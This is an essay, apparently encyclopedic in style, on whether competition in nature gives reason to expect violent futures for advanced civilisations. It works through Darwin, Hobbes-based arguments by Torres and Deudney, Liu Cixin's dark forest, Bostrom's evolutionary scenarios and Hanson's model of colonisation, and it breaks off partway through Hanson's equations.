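# Does competition in nature give reason to expect violent futures for advanced civilisations?

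## What the argument says

According to the argument from nature, living things struggle with one another for the means of life, so advanced civilisations will struggle in the same way, using force and with bad results. Here, "advanced civilisations" means societies with technology far beyond humanity's at present. Versions of the argument appear in writing on extraterrestrial life, in popular science and in work on what may become of humanity's descendants. It has no settled name or standard statement, so the version below is a reconstruction from writers who each assert some part of it and might well reject the whole.

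### The phrase and its history

The usual shorthand for the premise is "nature, red in tooth and claw". The phrase comes from *In Memoriam A. H. H.*, Alfred Tennyson's elegy for his friend Arthur Hallam. Tennyson published it in 1850, nine years before Darwin's *The Origin of Species*. In canto LVI he describes a man who trusted that God was love, though Nature, "red in tooth and claw / With ravine, shriek'd against his creed".

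*A Short Analysis of Tennyson's 'Nature Red in Tooth and Claw' Poem* (Interesting Literature, 2016) explains that the canto responds to geology. At university Tennyson had picked up catastrophism, the theory that sudden, violent disasters separated by long steady periods had produced the fossil record. Prehistoric "dragons" do tear at each other in the poem, but its theme is that whole species have gone extinct and humanity may follow them. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in an essay summarised by The Victorian Web, observed that the line has become a "canonical descriptor" of Darwinian evolution, although the geologists whose ideas lay behind it believed in successive creations, not evolution. A species that dies in a catastrophe has not lost to a competitor, so the phrase originally made a different point from the argument it is now used to support.

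Darwin's phrase "struggle for existence" covers much more than fighting. He uses it "in a large and metaphorical sense" that includes the dependence of one being on another and success in leaving offspring. Two dogs in a famine struggle with each other over food. A plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, though he says it is more properly called dependent on moisture. Mistletoe struggles with other fruit-bearing plants to attract birds that eat its berries and scatter its seeds. Of these, only the dogs might fight. Darwin's chapter doesn't use the term "mutual aid", which Peter Kropotkin later set against T. H. Huxley's harsher picture of nature, but it describes a similar idea when it says that some plants survive only in crowds, and so "save each other from utter destruction". The chapter ends with the consolation that "the war of nature is not incessant".

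### Appeals to nature about advanced civilisations

Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a survey of what science might infer about extraterrestrial life, asks whether war is universal. He lists vertebrates observed killing their own kind, including lions, hyenas, chimpanzees and seagulls, and adds the organised killing of army ants and weaver ants. He concludes that war should be familiar to many alien races to the extent that aggression is a recognised solution to ecological limits. He also writes that the dominant forms of competition on Earth, and "doubtless" on many other planets, involve some degree of physical aggression. He claims only that many intelligent and warlike minds probably exist, and denies that interstellar war is inevitable or even likely.

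In *Galactic Extremism*, Scharf (2019) argues that if Darwinian selection is universal, every species will contain outliers, some of them more ruthless than the rest and more capable of extreme acts. He suggests that these ruthless individuals, rather than overcrowding, may drive a species to spread between the stars. He admits at the outset that nobody knows anything about how other species in the cosmos would behave.

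The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum is more confident about the premise. Penguin Random House (2021) presented his book on alien life with the claim that Darwin's theory "applies throughout the universe". *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes passages in which Kershenbaum makes evolution by natural selection the first law of biology for complex life anywhere, and writes that violence "may be necessary for large-scale cooperation and innovation". That remark fits poorly with the argument from nature, because it implies that violence may help produce cooperation as well as threaten it.

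### The steps

Put together, these appeals suggest a chain of five steps:

1. Natural selection shapes life.
2. Natural selection produces competition.
3. Competition produces violence.
4. Advanced civilisations remain subject to the same process.
5. Therefore the future of advanced civilisations will be violent and harmful.

Each step can fail while the others stand.

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when its members vary, pass on their traits, and reproduce or persist at different rates because of those traits. In Darwin's example, a farmer sows several varieties of wheat together and resows the mixed seed, and within a few years the varieties that best suit the soil, or yield the most seed, supplant the others. The first step is well established for life on Earth but is a conjecture about life elsewhere, which is why Scharf introduces it with an "if". It may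 also fail for designed beings, whose traits need not result from differential survival. Steps 2 and 3 would then still be true of wheat and lions but would not apply to the civilisation in question.

Competition here means rivalry in which one party's gain in resources or influence reduces another's, with or without force. Two mistletoe seedlings on one branch compete in this sense. The second step reverses Darwin's reasoning, in which selection follows from the struggle. The struggle results from population growth. An annual plant that leaves two seeds a year would have 2ⁿ descendants after *n* years, or about a million after twenty. No country can support such growth for long, so most offspring must die.

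Selection can go on with little rivalry when a population isn't pressing on its resources. Darwin notes that in the Arctic and in absolute deserts the struggle is almost exclusively with the elements. An Arctic plant that stands the cold a little better will leave more seedlings without taking anything from its neighbours. He also says that the doctrine of Malthus, that population tends to outrun food, applies so forcefully to animals and plants because they have "no artificial increase of food, and no prudential restraint from marriage". A civilisation can increase its food supply and limit its births, though it may not do so for ever. The second step of the argument therefore needs an extra premise about population or appetite pressing on a limit, which does not follow from selection alone.

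Violence is the use of force to destroy, injure or dispossess a rival, as when one hyena pack attacks another. Competition can be lethal without it. Darwin watched a plot of turf, three feet by four, with twenty species growing on it. When the plants were left to grow freely, the more vigorous species crowded out nine of the others, which died. Killing can also occur without competition. Darwin marked 357 weed seedlings on a piece of cleared ground, and 295 of them died, mostly eaten by slugs and insects, which were their predators and not their rivals. Even animals that compete directly for the same thing can do so without injuring each other. *Xenology* mentions repelling rivals with chemicals or any other assault on the senses, and dominance orders that rest on ritualised fighting. So the third step may hold for some rivals and some prizes and fail for most.

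The fourth step requires civilisations to keep varying and passing on their differences, and those differences must keep determining which civilisations persist. Having begun in evolution is not enough. An institution strong enough to stop this competition would make the fourth step fail without affecting the first three. The clearest case is what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. One example would be a world government that could forbid a profitable but ruinous practice everywhere at once. Assadi adds in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, might stop the competition without a single ruler.

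The last step joins two predictions, that the future will be violent and that its outcome will be harmful, and neither implies the other. A harmful outcome is a long-run future that contains much suffering or little of value, whether or not anyone fights. Assadi retells an extreme case of Bostrom's that involves no violence. Digital minds have become the world's main inhabitants, and they lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them in economic competition. Conversely, a civilisation might fight one terrible war early on and then live well for a billion years. Wiblin, presenting an analysis of war in space for the organisation 80,000 Hours, frames the question as whether the universe ends up mostly peaceful or mostly violent. Predicting a mostly violent universe is a much stronger claim than predicting that violence will occur.

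Assadi also distinguishes an "evolutionary future", which is one that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farmers drew more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, their populations grew, and they tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Nobody chose this course for humanity. The definition does not depend on whether the future is good or bad, so an evolutionary future could still turn out to be worth having.

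### Precedent, mechanism and motive

The phrase "the same process" in step 4 is ambiguous. Writers have at least three connections between animals and civilisations in mind, and they often switch between them.

The argument can treat nature as a precedent. Many rivals in the living world have fought over scarce resources, and on this reading civilisations will be one more case of such rivalry. Freitas's list of species works this way, as does a Smithsonian Magazine article that cites the male lion who takes over a pride and kills his predecessor's cubs, and then proposes that "the same biological laws would apply to aliens". This reading requires civilisations to resemble animals in whatever respects make animals fight, but it does not require selection to act on civilisations now. How close the resemblance must be to support a prediction is a question for the theory of analogical argument.

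In another version of the argument, selection continues to operate in advanced civilisations. Assadi describes a civilisation that spreads through space without coordination. Colonists who use resources for anything other than copying themselves gradually lose out to those who use everything to reproduce and claim more space, until the latter dominate. This reasoning does not depend on how animals behave. Selection favours whatever spreads, so it favours violence only when fighting helps an agent spread, which depends on what the agent loses by fighting.

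Aggression can also be a motive inherited from past selection. Stephen Hawking expressed this view in an interview with *The Times* of London in March 2017. *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally ‘Destroy Us All’* (Abramson, 2017) reports that he thought aggression had brought survival advantages since civilisation began. *Stephen Hawking* (CBS News) quotes him as calling it "hard-wired into our genes by Darwinian evolution" and warning that, with present technology, it might destroy humanity in a nuclear or biological war. He was speaking only of humans, and he thought that logic and reason could control the instinct. On this view, the motive could persist even after selection for it had stopped. But the argument requires later generations to keep the motive, and a society able to alter its members' drives, or to replace them with minds built differently, might not preserve it.

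The readings can reinforce one another. Freitas quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson on a band of intelligent social predators that disposes of a neighbouring band, takes its territory, leaves more descendants as a result, and remembers the success well enough to repeat it. In this example, the motive and the mechanism strengthen each other. But an objection to one reading does not apply as easily to the others. Evidence that animals often cooperate weakens the precedent but does little to weaken the case for the mechanism. A singleton could stop the mechanism but leave an aggressive temperament in place, perhaps in the singleton itself.

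### Who the rivals are

Writers also differ over who would fight whom. The nearest rivals are factions within one civilisation. Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* compares nation states to bodies and people to cells, but notes that human societies, unlike bodies, keep Darwinian conflict going among their own parts, in markets, political contests and the pursuit of status. Much of that conflict follows shared rules and involves no force. A civilisation may also be less united than it looks from a distance. Scharf warns against the "monocultural fallacy", the notion that an entire species will think alike.

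Other rivals would be settlers from the same civilisation whose values, and perhaps bodies, had diverged over a long separation. The colonists in Assadi's scenario are an example. Because they share an origin, their ancestors could in principle have bound them to an agreement before the groups separated, if any agreement can last over such distances and times.

Civilisations that arose independently share no ancestor and have inherited no agreement with each other. Hanson, in *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*, estimates that humanity will meet expansive aliens in roughly a billion years. A singleton governing our own civilisation would not bind them. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with pointing out that the problem of halting competition arises again whenever civilisations from different planets meet, but sets it aside to keep his paper manageable. The inherited-motive reading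 is also weakest here, because human ancestry does not show what aliens inherited from their own ancestors.

It is unclear which of these rivals would be most dangerous. Darwin held that the struggle is almost always most severe between members of the same species, and generally more severe between related species than between distant ones, because close relatives need the same food and the same places. If civilisations follow this pattern, factions within a civilisation and closely related civilisations should compete hardest. Unrelated civilisations might barely compete if, as Freitas imagines, they prefer different classes of star. Yet Freitas expects war to become more frequent as heritage diverges. He cites the jurist Quincy Wright in support, although the passage he quotes concerns cultural differences within a single state. The two expectations are compatible, because unrelated civilisations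 may have less to fight over but also less to restrain them from war.

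## The view that scattered civilisations will fight

The fullest case for expecting violence is "Space colonization and suffering risks", a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* by Émile Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres. Torres also wrote a shorter version for general readers, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). It assumes that no other species in the universe can colonise space, so the rivals are humanity's own descendants, scattered over many planets. Torres draws partly on evolutionary biology but mainly on the theory of international relations.

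### Hobbes's three motives for violence

Torres starts from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who asked how people would behave with no government over them. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. People of similar ability have similar hopes, and when two of them want something they can't both have, they become enemies. Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition, which he uses in a narrower sense than rivalry over resources in general, makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, by which he means distrust, makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over things as small as a smile or a difference of opinion.

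Torres relies mainly on distrust, because it can set peaceful people against each other. Someone who builds and plants on good land can expect others to band together and take it, and whoever takes it then faces the same danger. Hobbes thinks the reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means overpowering everyone who could become a threat before they act. Even modest people must do this, he argues, because some men enjoy conquest for its own sake, and a neighbour who only defended himself would not hold out against them for long.

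Hobbes argues that promises don't solve the problem, because they bind people only through fear of what will happen if they break them. Whoever disarms first, trusting a promise, makes himself prey. So nobody can safely disarm until there is a common power strong enough to frighten everyone. Until then people are at war even when nobody is fighting, because Hobbes defines war as any period in which everyone knows that the others are willing to fight. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

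### Why no government could keep the peace in space

Torres argues that no common power could govern a settled galaxy, and that deterrence, the usual substitute, would fail as well.

Each planet and large space habitat would have its own environment, so natural selection would turn the settlers into new species, as it does with animals on islands. Torres expects "cyborgization", the rebuilding of bodies and brains with technology, to change them much more than natural selection would. Their languages, religions and political institutions would diverge too. Eventually one population might be unable to understand another's intentions, or might doubt that the others were conscious and so feel no duty to spare them.

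Populations in this position face what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. For example, someone who is unsure of a neighbour buys a knife for protection. The neighbour can't tell whether the knife is for defence or attack, and buys a gun. Each precaution looks like a threat and prompts another, even though neither neighbour wanted to fight.

Distance would keep any government from stepping in. Torres compares such a government to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery, and gives the example of Gliese 581 d, a reported planet 20.4 light-years from Earth. A message sent there in 2018 would arrive in 2038. A ship that left the same year at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive in 2098, and news of its arrival would reach Earth in 2118.

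Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites Kevin Kohler, who suggests from the history of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires that a government can't hold territory more than about three months away by message or six months away by army. Gottlieb concludes that a government could hold territory up to about six light-months from its centre, although the three-month limit on messages seems to halve that. Mars is well within either distance, but the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, is far beyond both.

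The United States and the Soviet Union had no government above them during the Cold War either, and each held back because the other could retaliate. Torres doubts that deterrence would work among possibly billions of species. A victim might never learn who had attacked it, so an attacker who expected to stay anonymous would not fear retaliation. Redirected asteroids and stranger weapons might also destroy a victim before it could respond. In a reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković (2019) disputes the physics of the more extreme weapons and expects defenders to have the advantage. But if deterrence fails, a population may attack a neighbour without malice, only because the neighbour might attack later, which is the motive Hobbes called anticipation.

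Natural selection matters to Torres's argument only because it helps to explain why the settlers become different species, and Torres attributes more of that change to technology. Cultural divergence, slow messages, anonymous attacks and weak defences would all remain if selection stopped. Evidence that animals are violent therefore adds little support to Torres's argument, which would still apply to a civilisation that controlled its own evolution. Ćirković's claim that postbiological beings would lose their aggressive drives answers only part of the argument, because distrust can lead to war between parties that have no such drives.

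### From possible war to likely war

The philosopher John Danaher set out the argument as premises in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), an essay on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To keep the peace in space, and so avoid a catastrophic interstellar war, people need an interstellar Leviathan, that is, some set of institutions able to maintain order.
2. Nobody will be able to build an adequate one.
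3. Therefore, if humanity colonises space, it cannot avoid the possibility of a catastrophic interstellar war.

Danaher deliberately worded the conclusion modestly. He thinks the modest version is the best reading of Torres, but adds that Torres sometimes seems to claim that war is likely. Torres does make this stronger claim, calling it "fairly obvious" in the Nautilus article that conflict will be extremely difficult to avoid. In a passage that Ćirković quotes from the *Futures* paper, Torres also describes a Hobbesian state of war as following from "the most probable results" of colonisation.

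The argument supports the stronger claim only if premise 1 means that peace never lasts without a government. The premises then imply that war will come, which is more than Danaher's conclusion states. But premise 1 is false on Earth if read this way. Denmark and Sweden fought each other repeatedly for centuries but have not gone to war since 1814, with no Leviathan over them. Premise 1 is more plausible if it means that only a government can guarantee peace, but the premises then imply only that peace in space would not be guaranteed.

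With enough civilisations, war somewhere may be likely even if any given pair is unlikely to fight. Suppose there are ten million pairs of neighbouring civilisations, and each pair independently has a one-in-a-million chance of war in some period. The chance that every pair stays at peace is (1 − 10⁻⁶) raised to the power 10⁷, or about 0.00005, so at least one war is almost certain. But on average only ten pairs would be fighting, so the universe would still be overwhelmingly peaceful.

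Small risks like these would make the universe mostly violent only if wars spread, or if a single attacker could have a weapon that destroys everyone. Torres mentions one possible weapon, a powerful particle accelerator. Some physicists have speculated that the universe is in a "metastable" state, and that such an accelerator might tip it into a more stable one, creating a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. If such a weapon were possible, one suicidal cult would be enough to destroy everyone, but this is the most speculative part of the case.

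Torres wants humanity to delay colonisation for as long as it can, and defends this with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule, the mere possibility of the war may be enough to justify delay, and its probability hardly matters. Danaher objects that such reasoning would also call for extreme caution about many everyday activities, and that people who reason this way are the most inclined to strike first against a speculative threat. The argument from nature is about whether to expect the war, and a rule for choosing under uncertainty gives no reason to expect it.

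### Peace without a common power

The most obvious objection is that states on Earth have no Leviathan over them and are still often at peace. Some scholars hold that democracies tend not to fight each other, and others hold the same of countries that trade to their mutual benefit. Torres replies, in Danaher's account, that nothing guarantees that colonies will all be democracies or will trade with one another. This is a good reason to doubt that peace is assured, but it does little to show that war is likely, because democracy and trade could keep many colonies at peace without extending to all of them. A better reply would be that democracy and trade may be weak causes of peace between the stars, because moving goods is slow and a "democracy" of redesigned minds may have little in common with its neighbours.

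Hobbes himself thought anarchy among governments much less terrible than anarchy among individuals. Kings, he says, live "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But they also protect their subjects' work, so their rivalry does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government. A settled planet is more like a kingdom than a lone man, since its people can farm, build and do science while they watch their neighbours. Torres's argument therefore depends on the new weapons, because a weapon that could destroy a planet at one blow would leave a whole society as exposed as Hobbes's individuals, whom anyone can kill.

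Danaher himself objects that colonies would have less reason to fight if they had separate resources and cultures and seldom communicated. He says people fall into Hobbes's trap when they are in conflict over scarce resources and face an obvious threat from someone who could take them. He asks why he should care what his neighbours 200 light-years away are doing, and suggests that a crowded Earth may be more dangerous.

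*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) gives this objection slight support. It combines equations for the spread of civilisations with a model of disputes between them, and runs both in a video-game engine. Even colossal civilisations left large gaps between their colonies, where small civilisations could survive. This illustrates how one power could dominate a galaxy without eliminating the others, though the simulation can't show how real civilisations would behave.

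Torres can answer that civilisations don't need a quarrel over resources to distrust each other, because a neighbour might attack one day. On Torres's account, many species would be too far apart to threaten each other, but each would still have a huge number in its "galactic backyard". But Hobbes's people distrust each other largely because each has something that another wants. Civilisations that want nothing from each other would need some other reason for fear, such as a hostile creed. Danaher mentions one of Torres's scenarios, in which colonists adopt an extreme negative utilitarianism and set out to end all suffering by killing everything that can suffer. Such colonists would endanger anyone within reach of their weapons, however plentiful resources were. The case for probable war then depends on how often such creeds arise and gain control of the necessary weapons, which nobody knows.

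Distance also makes both government and attack harder. Within the Solar System, colonies could easily harm each other, but messages take only minutes or hours, a delay Ćirković considers trivial. Between neighbouring stars, messages take years or decades, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer than they do now. Kohler's estimate of three months suggests this comparison is too generous for people with ordinary lifespans. Over thousands of light-years, government looks hopeless, but an attack would also take thousands of years to arrive. Torres's argument is strongest for populations between these extremes, which are close enough to attack each other but too far apart to be governed together.

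The same danger may arise without scattering. Ćirković points out that people who can redesign their minds and bodies will become very diverse without leaving Earth, where enemies could reach each other far more easily. Gottlieb likewise asks how the risks of colonisation compare with those humanity would face anyway.

### Deudney on a world government with neighbours

Torres credits the political scientist Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) as an inspiration. Deudney writes mostly about the Solar System, where colonies would be near enough to fight. Milligan's *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (2024) quotes Deudney's prediction that expansion will probably bring "highly violent war", extreme oppression and, eventually, human extinction. Deudney wants humanity to give up colonisation for at least several centuries.

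Several of Deudney's reasons resemble Torres's, including the divergence of species and the use of asteroids as weapons. Crawford (2022), in a review of *Dark Skies*, explains one that is different. If humanity stays on Earth and unites under one government, that government has no outside enemies to arm against. Once there are independent colonies, it is only one world government among many and has to prepare for war with the others. Those preparations may push it towards tyranny at home. Torres doubts that a common power could ever arise in space, while on Deudney's account colonisation could also spoil one that already existed on Earth. This argument does not depend on natural selection, since it would hold even if the colonists remained ordinary human beings.

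Crawford replies that colonies could belong to a federal world government from the start. He notes that the United States governs Hawaii, and that messages now cross the Solar System faster than they crossed the thirteen American states in 1787. Deudney considers federation but thinks it impractical, citing failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford finds that comparison forced, because a world government and the first colonies would probably develop over the same period. But his comparison with 1787 covers only messages. Ships still take months to reach Mars, so a federal government would hear of a revolt there long before its ships could arrive.

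Crawford favours expansion into space but largely agrees with Deudney about asteroids. He thinks that if nobody can curb anarchy between planets, a deliberate asteroid strike on Earth is almost certainly more likely in the next few centuries than a natural impact big enough to destroy civilisation. Milligan notes that the technology for aiming an asteroid at Earth could also turn one away, so the greatest danger might be temporary. He mainly doubts that anyone can know the dominant tendency of such a complex system well enough to predict where it will end.

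### The dark forest

The rivals Torres describes have common ancestors and may have known of each other from the start. Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, published in Chinese in 2008, makes a similar argument about strangers. Its characters start from the assumptions that every civilisation puts survival first and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

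When two civilisations discover each other, neither can tell whether the other is peaceful, or whether the other thinks *it* is peaceful, and so on without end. People on Earth can resolve such suspicions by talking, but a single exchange between stars may take decades. In that time a less advanced civilisation might make a sudden technological leap and overtake its neighbour unnoticed. Sparing a weaker civilisation is therefore dangerous, and destroying it at once looks safer than answering it. Liu compares each civilisation to an armed hunter in a dark forest who fires at any sign of life. The survivors are the ones who keep quiet, which would explain why humanity has heard from nobody.

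*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes an extreme version of the unseen leap. On a ship moving very close to the speed of light, less than an hour might pass while a year went by in the rest of the galaxy. The crew could find that dangerous rivals had appeared almost overnight.

That paper also separates two policies that Liu's novel combines. It uses "Dark Forest" for hiding from possible enemies and "Berserker hypothesis" for sending probes to destroy them first. *Where to Search For Life* (2026), a playful paper that treats science fiction as evidence, presents the dark forest only as an argument for hiding: if any advanced species might be hostile, civilisations should avoid contact at all costs. It traces the idea back to Murray Leinster's fiction in 1945. Civilisations that only hide might never go to war, so predicting violence also requires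 the argument for striking first.

A simple comparison shows what that argument requires. Let *p* be the probability that a stranger, if left alone, will eventually destroy one's civilisation. Let *q* be the probability that one's civilisation perishes even after striking first, because the attack fails or a witness retaliates. Destruction costs *L*, the strike costs *c*, and *b* is the benefit that peaceful contact would have brought. Striking is better than waiting only if

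*pL* > *qL* + *c* + *b*, which is the same as *p* − *q* > (*c* + *b*)/*L*.

If survival matters more than everything else, *L* is enormous, the right-hand side is close to zero, and the decision depends on whether *p* is greater than *q*. Suspicion and sudden technological growth are reasons to think *p* is high, but not that *q* is low. For *q* to be low, the attacker must destroy every part of its target, including colonies it may not have found, without any third party tracing the attack. Hiding might also reduce *p* with fewer resources than an attack would.

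This argument does not depend on competition in nature. The forest is an illustration, and its hunters are armed people, not animals. Liu's assumption that civilisations grow endlessly on a fixed supply of matter resembles Darwin's reason for the struggle for existence. But a designed being with no evolutionary history would make the same decision to strike if it valued survival and distrusted strangers. Facts about animals would matter only if they helped to estimate how likely a stranger was to attack.

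The political scientist Andrew Kydd made an argument about states that challenges this reasoning. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on the dark forest, cites his article "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other" (1997). Kydd argued that states which want only security can show it by doing things that an aggressor would be unwilling to do, such as giving up weapons suited to attack. If he is right, suspicion alone should rarely lead such states to war. This is a stronger objection to Torres than to Liu, because Torres's colonies could know where their neighbours are and watch what they do for centuries. Liu's hunters would have to reveal themselves to send any signal, and might be shot before anyone understood it. Two civilisations that survived first contact, though, would have time to show restraint, and each would already have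 some evidence that the other had chosen not to fire.

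## The view that competition can destroy what matters without war

In Torres's and Liu's arguments, civilisations lose what they value through war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), describes how they could lose it without war, because those who spend time and resources on anything enjoyable may fall behind those who don't.

Bostrom argues against the optimistic belief, which he calls Panglossian, that evolution will keep improving things because it has already produced consciousness, language and reason. He replies that past progress may have been luck. Suppose life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Anyone able to ask the question would still live on one of the other planets and see a long record of progress. Even if progress was close to inevitable until now, it could stop. Bostrom asks whether, even without a nuclear war,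 pandemic or other sudden disaster, intelligent life could keep growing more complex yet lose everything that makes it worth having.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

The scenario of "the mindless outsourcers" begins with uploading, in which technicians scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Engineers then learn to separate minds into modules, for arithmetic, language and so on, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload can save effort by hiring specialist modules to take over its arithmetic, then its language, and finally decisions about its own life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves get less done, and over time they lose out to uploads that outsource everything.

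The resulting economy could be rich and highly intelligent but contain no conscious beings. Bostrom points out that people usually value corporations and states only for what they do for human beings, since a corporation feels nothing itself. In a world that contained only such systems, no one would benefit from the wealth. Bostrom worries that none of the machines would be conscious. He doesn't mind if machines replace biological humans, because he thinks a conscious mind on a computer matters as much as any other.

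This scenario assumes that minds can be split into parts that work better separately, which may be false. A mathematics module might have to fit one particular language module, in which case the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom grants this possibility but sees no good reason to be confident of it. The scenario also assumes that unconscious systems can do whatever conscious ones do, and nobody knows whether they can.

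In "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but have very few experiences worth having. Humans enjoy humour, love, games and art for their own sake, and Bostrom thinks these tastes helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. They might not help in a future economy, where selection might favour workers who do nothing but repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

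Art and play might survive as a kind of advertising. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit bird can bear, so peahens choose mates by it, and some human display may work the same way. Bostrom is sceptical because much of the display in nature serves sexual selection, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying themselves. Advanced beings could also prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, much as a lender today checks a customer's bank statements. Some displays also have little value in themselves. For example, at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth.

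### Why present life is a poor guide

Bostrom argues that these scenarios are plausible even though people today have leisure and, in rich countries, few children. He says human nature is in "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that people's evolved desires don't fit the conditions they now live in. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks. Few men do, because people evolved desires for sex and for raising children, but no great desire for descendants as such. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, selection would favour people who did want descendants, or who had an aversion to contraception. Culture might produce the same result sooner. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children each on average.

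Biology also slows population growth, since a newborn takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would already be an adult, so an upload population might double within days. Resources couldn't keep up, and slower copying would only delay the shortage. A civilisation that expanded in every direction at the speed of light would occupy a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Between its 10,000th and 20,000th years, the sphere would become eight times larger. In the same period, a population that doubled once a century would double a hundred times, which multiplies it by about 10³⁰.

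Bostrom concludes that unless society limits reproduction, average income will fall until people are too poor to copy themselves often. On his account, the past two centuries seem to refute Malthus because people have not wanted the largest possible families and could not have had them quickly anyway. If he is right, there is a reason to expect population to press on resources, which the argument from nature lacked at its second step. Not all uploads would have to want copies of themselves. A few would be enough, since their copies would share the wish.

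### Losing everything and losing a share

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake. Their rivals could gradually acquire all their resources until the eudaemonic agents die out, as usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. But the eudaemonic agents could also keep everything they have while their rivals grow. If they hold 100 star systems throughout and their rivals go from 100 to 9,900, their share falls from half to 1%. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the rivals have taken matter and energy that could have supported good lives.

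This would be a different kind of disaster, though, because a hundred star systems full of good lives would still exist, and their inhabitants might have no complaint. Bostrom allows that eudaemonic agents could gain from the presence of other kinds of agent, if those agents enlarged the total supply of resources. Unconscious robots that owned property might do this. So when eudaemonic agents' share of resources falls, they lose only if their rivals take resources they would otherwise have had.

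Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect eudaemonic agents from extinction, although secure property rights would seem to let them survive by keeping what they own. Powerful rivals might rob them, either by force in a coup or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents might also change their values, or have descendants with different ones. And their survival may be a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they pay for it. A million people might all want such agents to exist in the distant future, yet let them die out because each leaves the others to fund them.

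War might even be better for some eudaemonic agents than peaceful competition. Bostrom would not expect a general war over resources to put all the eudaemonic agents on one side. Alliances would mix them with other agents and might shift. Advanced agents could form strategic alliances, which plants and animals can't, so the less efficient kind might survive, even though one species often dies out when two depend on the same resources. Agents might even let others scan their minds to prove that they had joined an alliance permanently. Coalitions would then bargain for members when the war began, and some eudaemonic agents might obtain permanent protection from the winning side.

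Bostrom assumes that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, and he regards the war as a harmful and risky detour. But if he is right, what matters can be lost without violence and can survive a war, because unrestrained economic competition rewards efficiency, while a victorious alliance can protect members who are inefficient.

### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution

Bostrom doesn't think society could prevent the rivals from appearing, since growth and learning would produce new kinds of mind even if copying were perfect. He proposes changing the incentives instead. A government could, for example, tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise minds that keep their own functions.

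A government with competitors would struggle to maintain this policy, because it reduces output. Rival powers that cared only about output would outgrow that government. Selection would then continue among the powers, even if the policy had stopped it within that government's borders. A government that foresaw this might drop the policy before being overtaken. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could maintain such a policy, because it has no outside competitors. The winning alliance he describes would be a kind of singleton, and he argues that people could reach the same result with fewer resources by agreement.

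A singleton need not control everyone's life. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship and a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself. He suggests holding a singleton together across space by giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. The colonists would then police themselves, which would avoid Torres's problem of a police force that arrives too late. Nobody knows how to create such a desire, but Bostrom says a singleton could delay wide colonisation until it knew how.

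His "only" may be too strong. Assadi's alternative, a strong advantage for defenders, would let a small power keep policies that slow its growth even as its neighbours outgrew it. Its share would still shrink, so this would prevent extinction but not the lost opportunity.

Bostrom presents all of this as a possibility. He writes that there is "no strong reason either for or against" assuming that evolution leads to such futures by default, and he recommends agnosticism. He also warns that a singleton might itself become a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

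### Hanson's race to the stars

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had already modelled selection among space colonists mathematically, to replace astronomers' intuitions about alien societies with economic theory. One of those astronomers, Michael Papagiannis, had also appealed to natural selection, but he predicted a galaxy full of "highly ethical and spiritual civilizations" because he thought only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive its limits. In Hanson's model, selection instead acts at the frontier of colonisation, where it favours those who move fastest.

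In the model, "seeds" fly to "oases" such as stars and found colonies, which grow and then launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that the first seed to land at an empty oasis keeps it, because he doesn't see how anyone could enforce property rights in unclaimed systems when ships travel near the speed of light. Colonies act independently, and their values differ or can change. The process must also run long enough for selection to work.

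Each colony must decide when to launch. If it stays longer, it gathers more resources and can send more seeds, but its descendants start later. Let *s* be the time it stays, *x* the distance its seeds fly and *v* their speed. A generation then takes *T* = *s* + *x*/*v*, and the line of descent advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. The number of seeds that survive the journey is

*G* = *R*/(*CA*),

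where *R* is the colony's resources after it has paid for its launching equipment, *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive.

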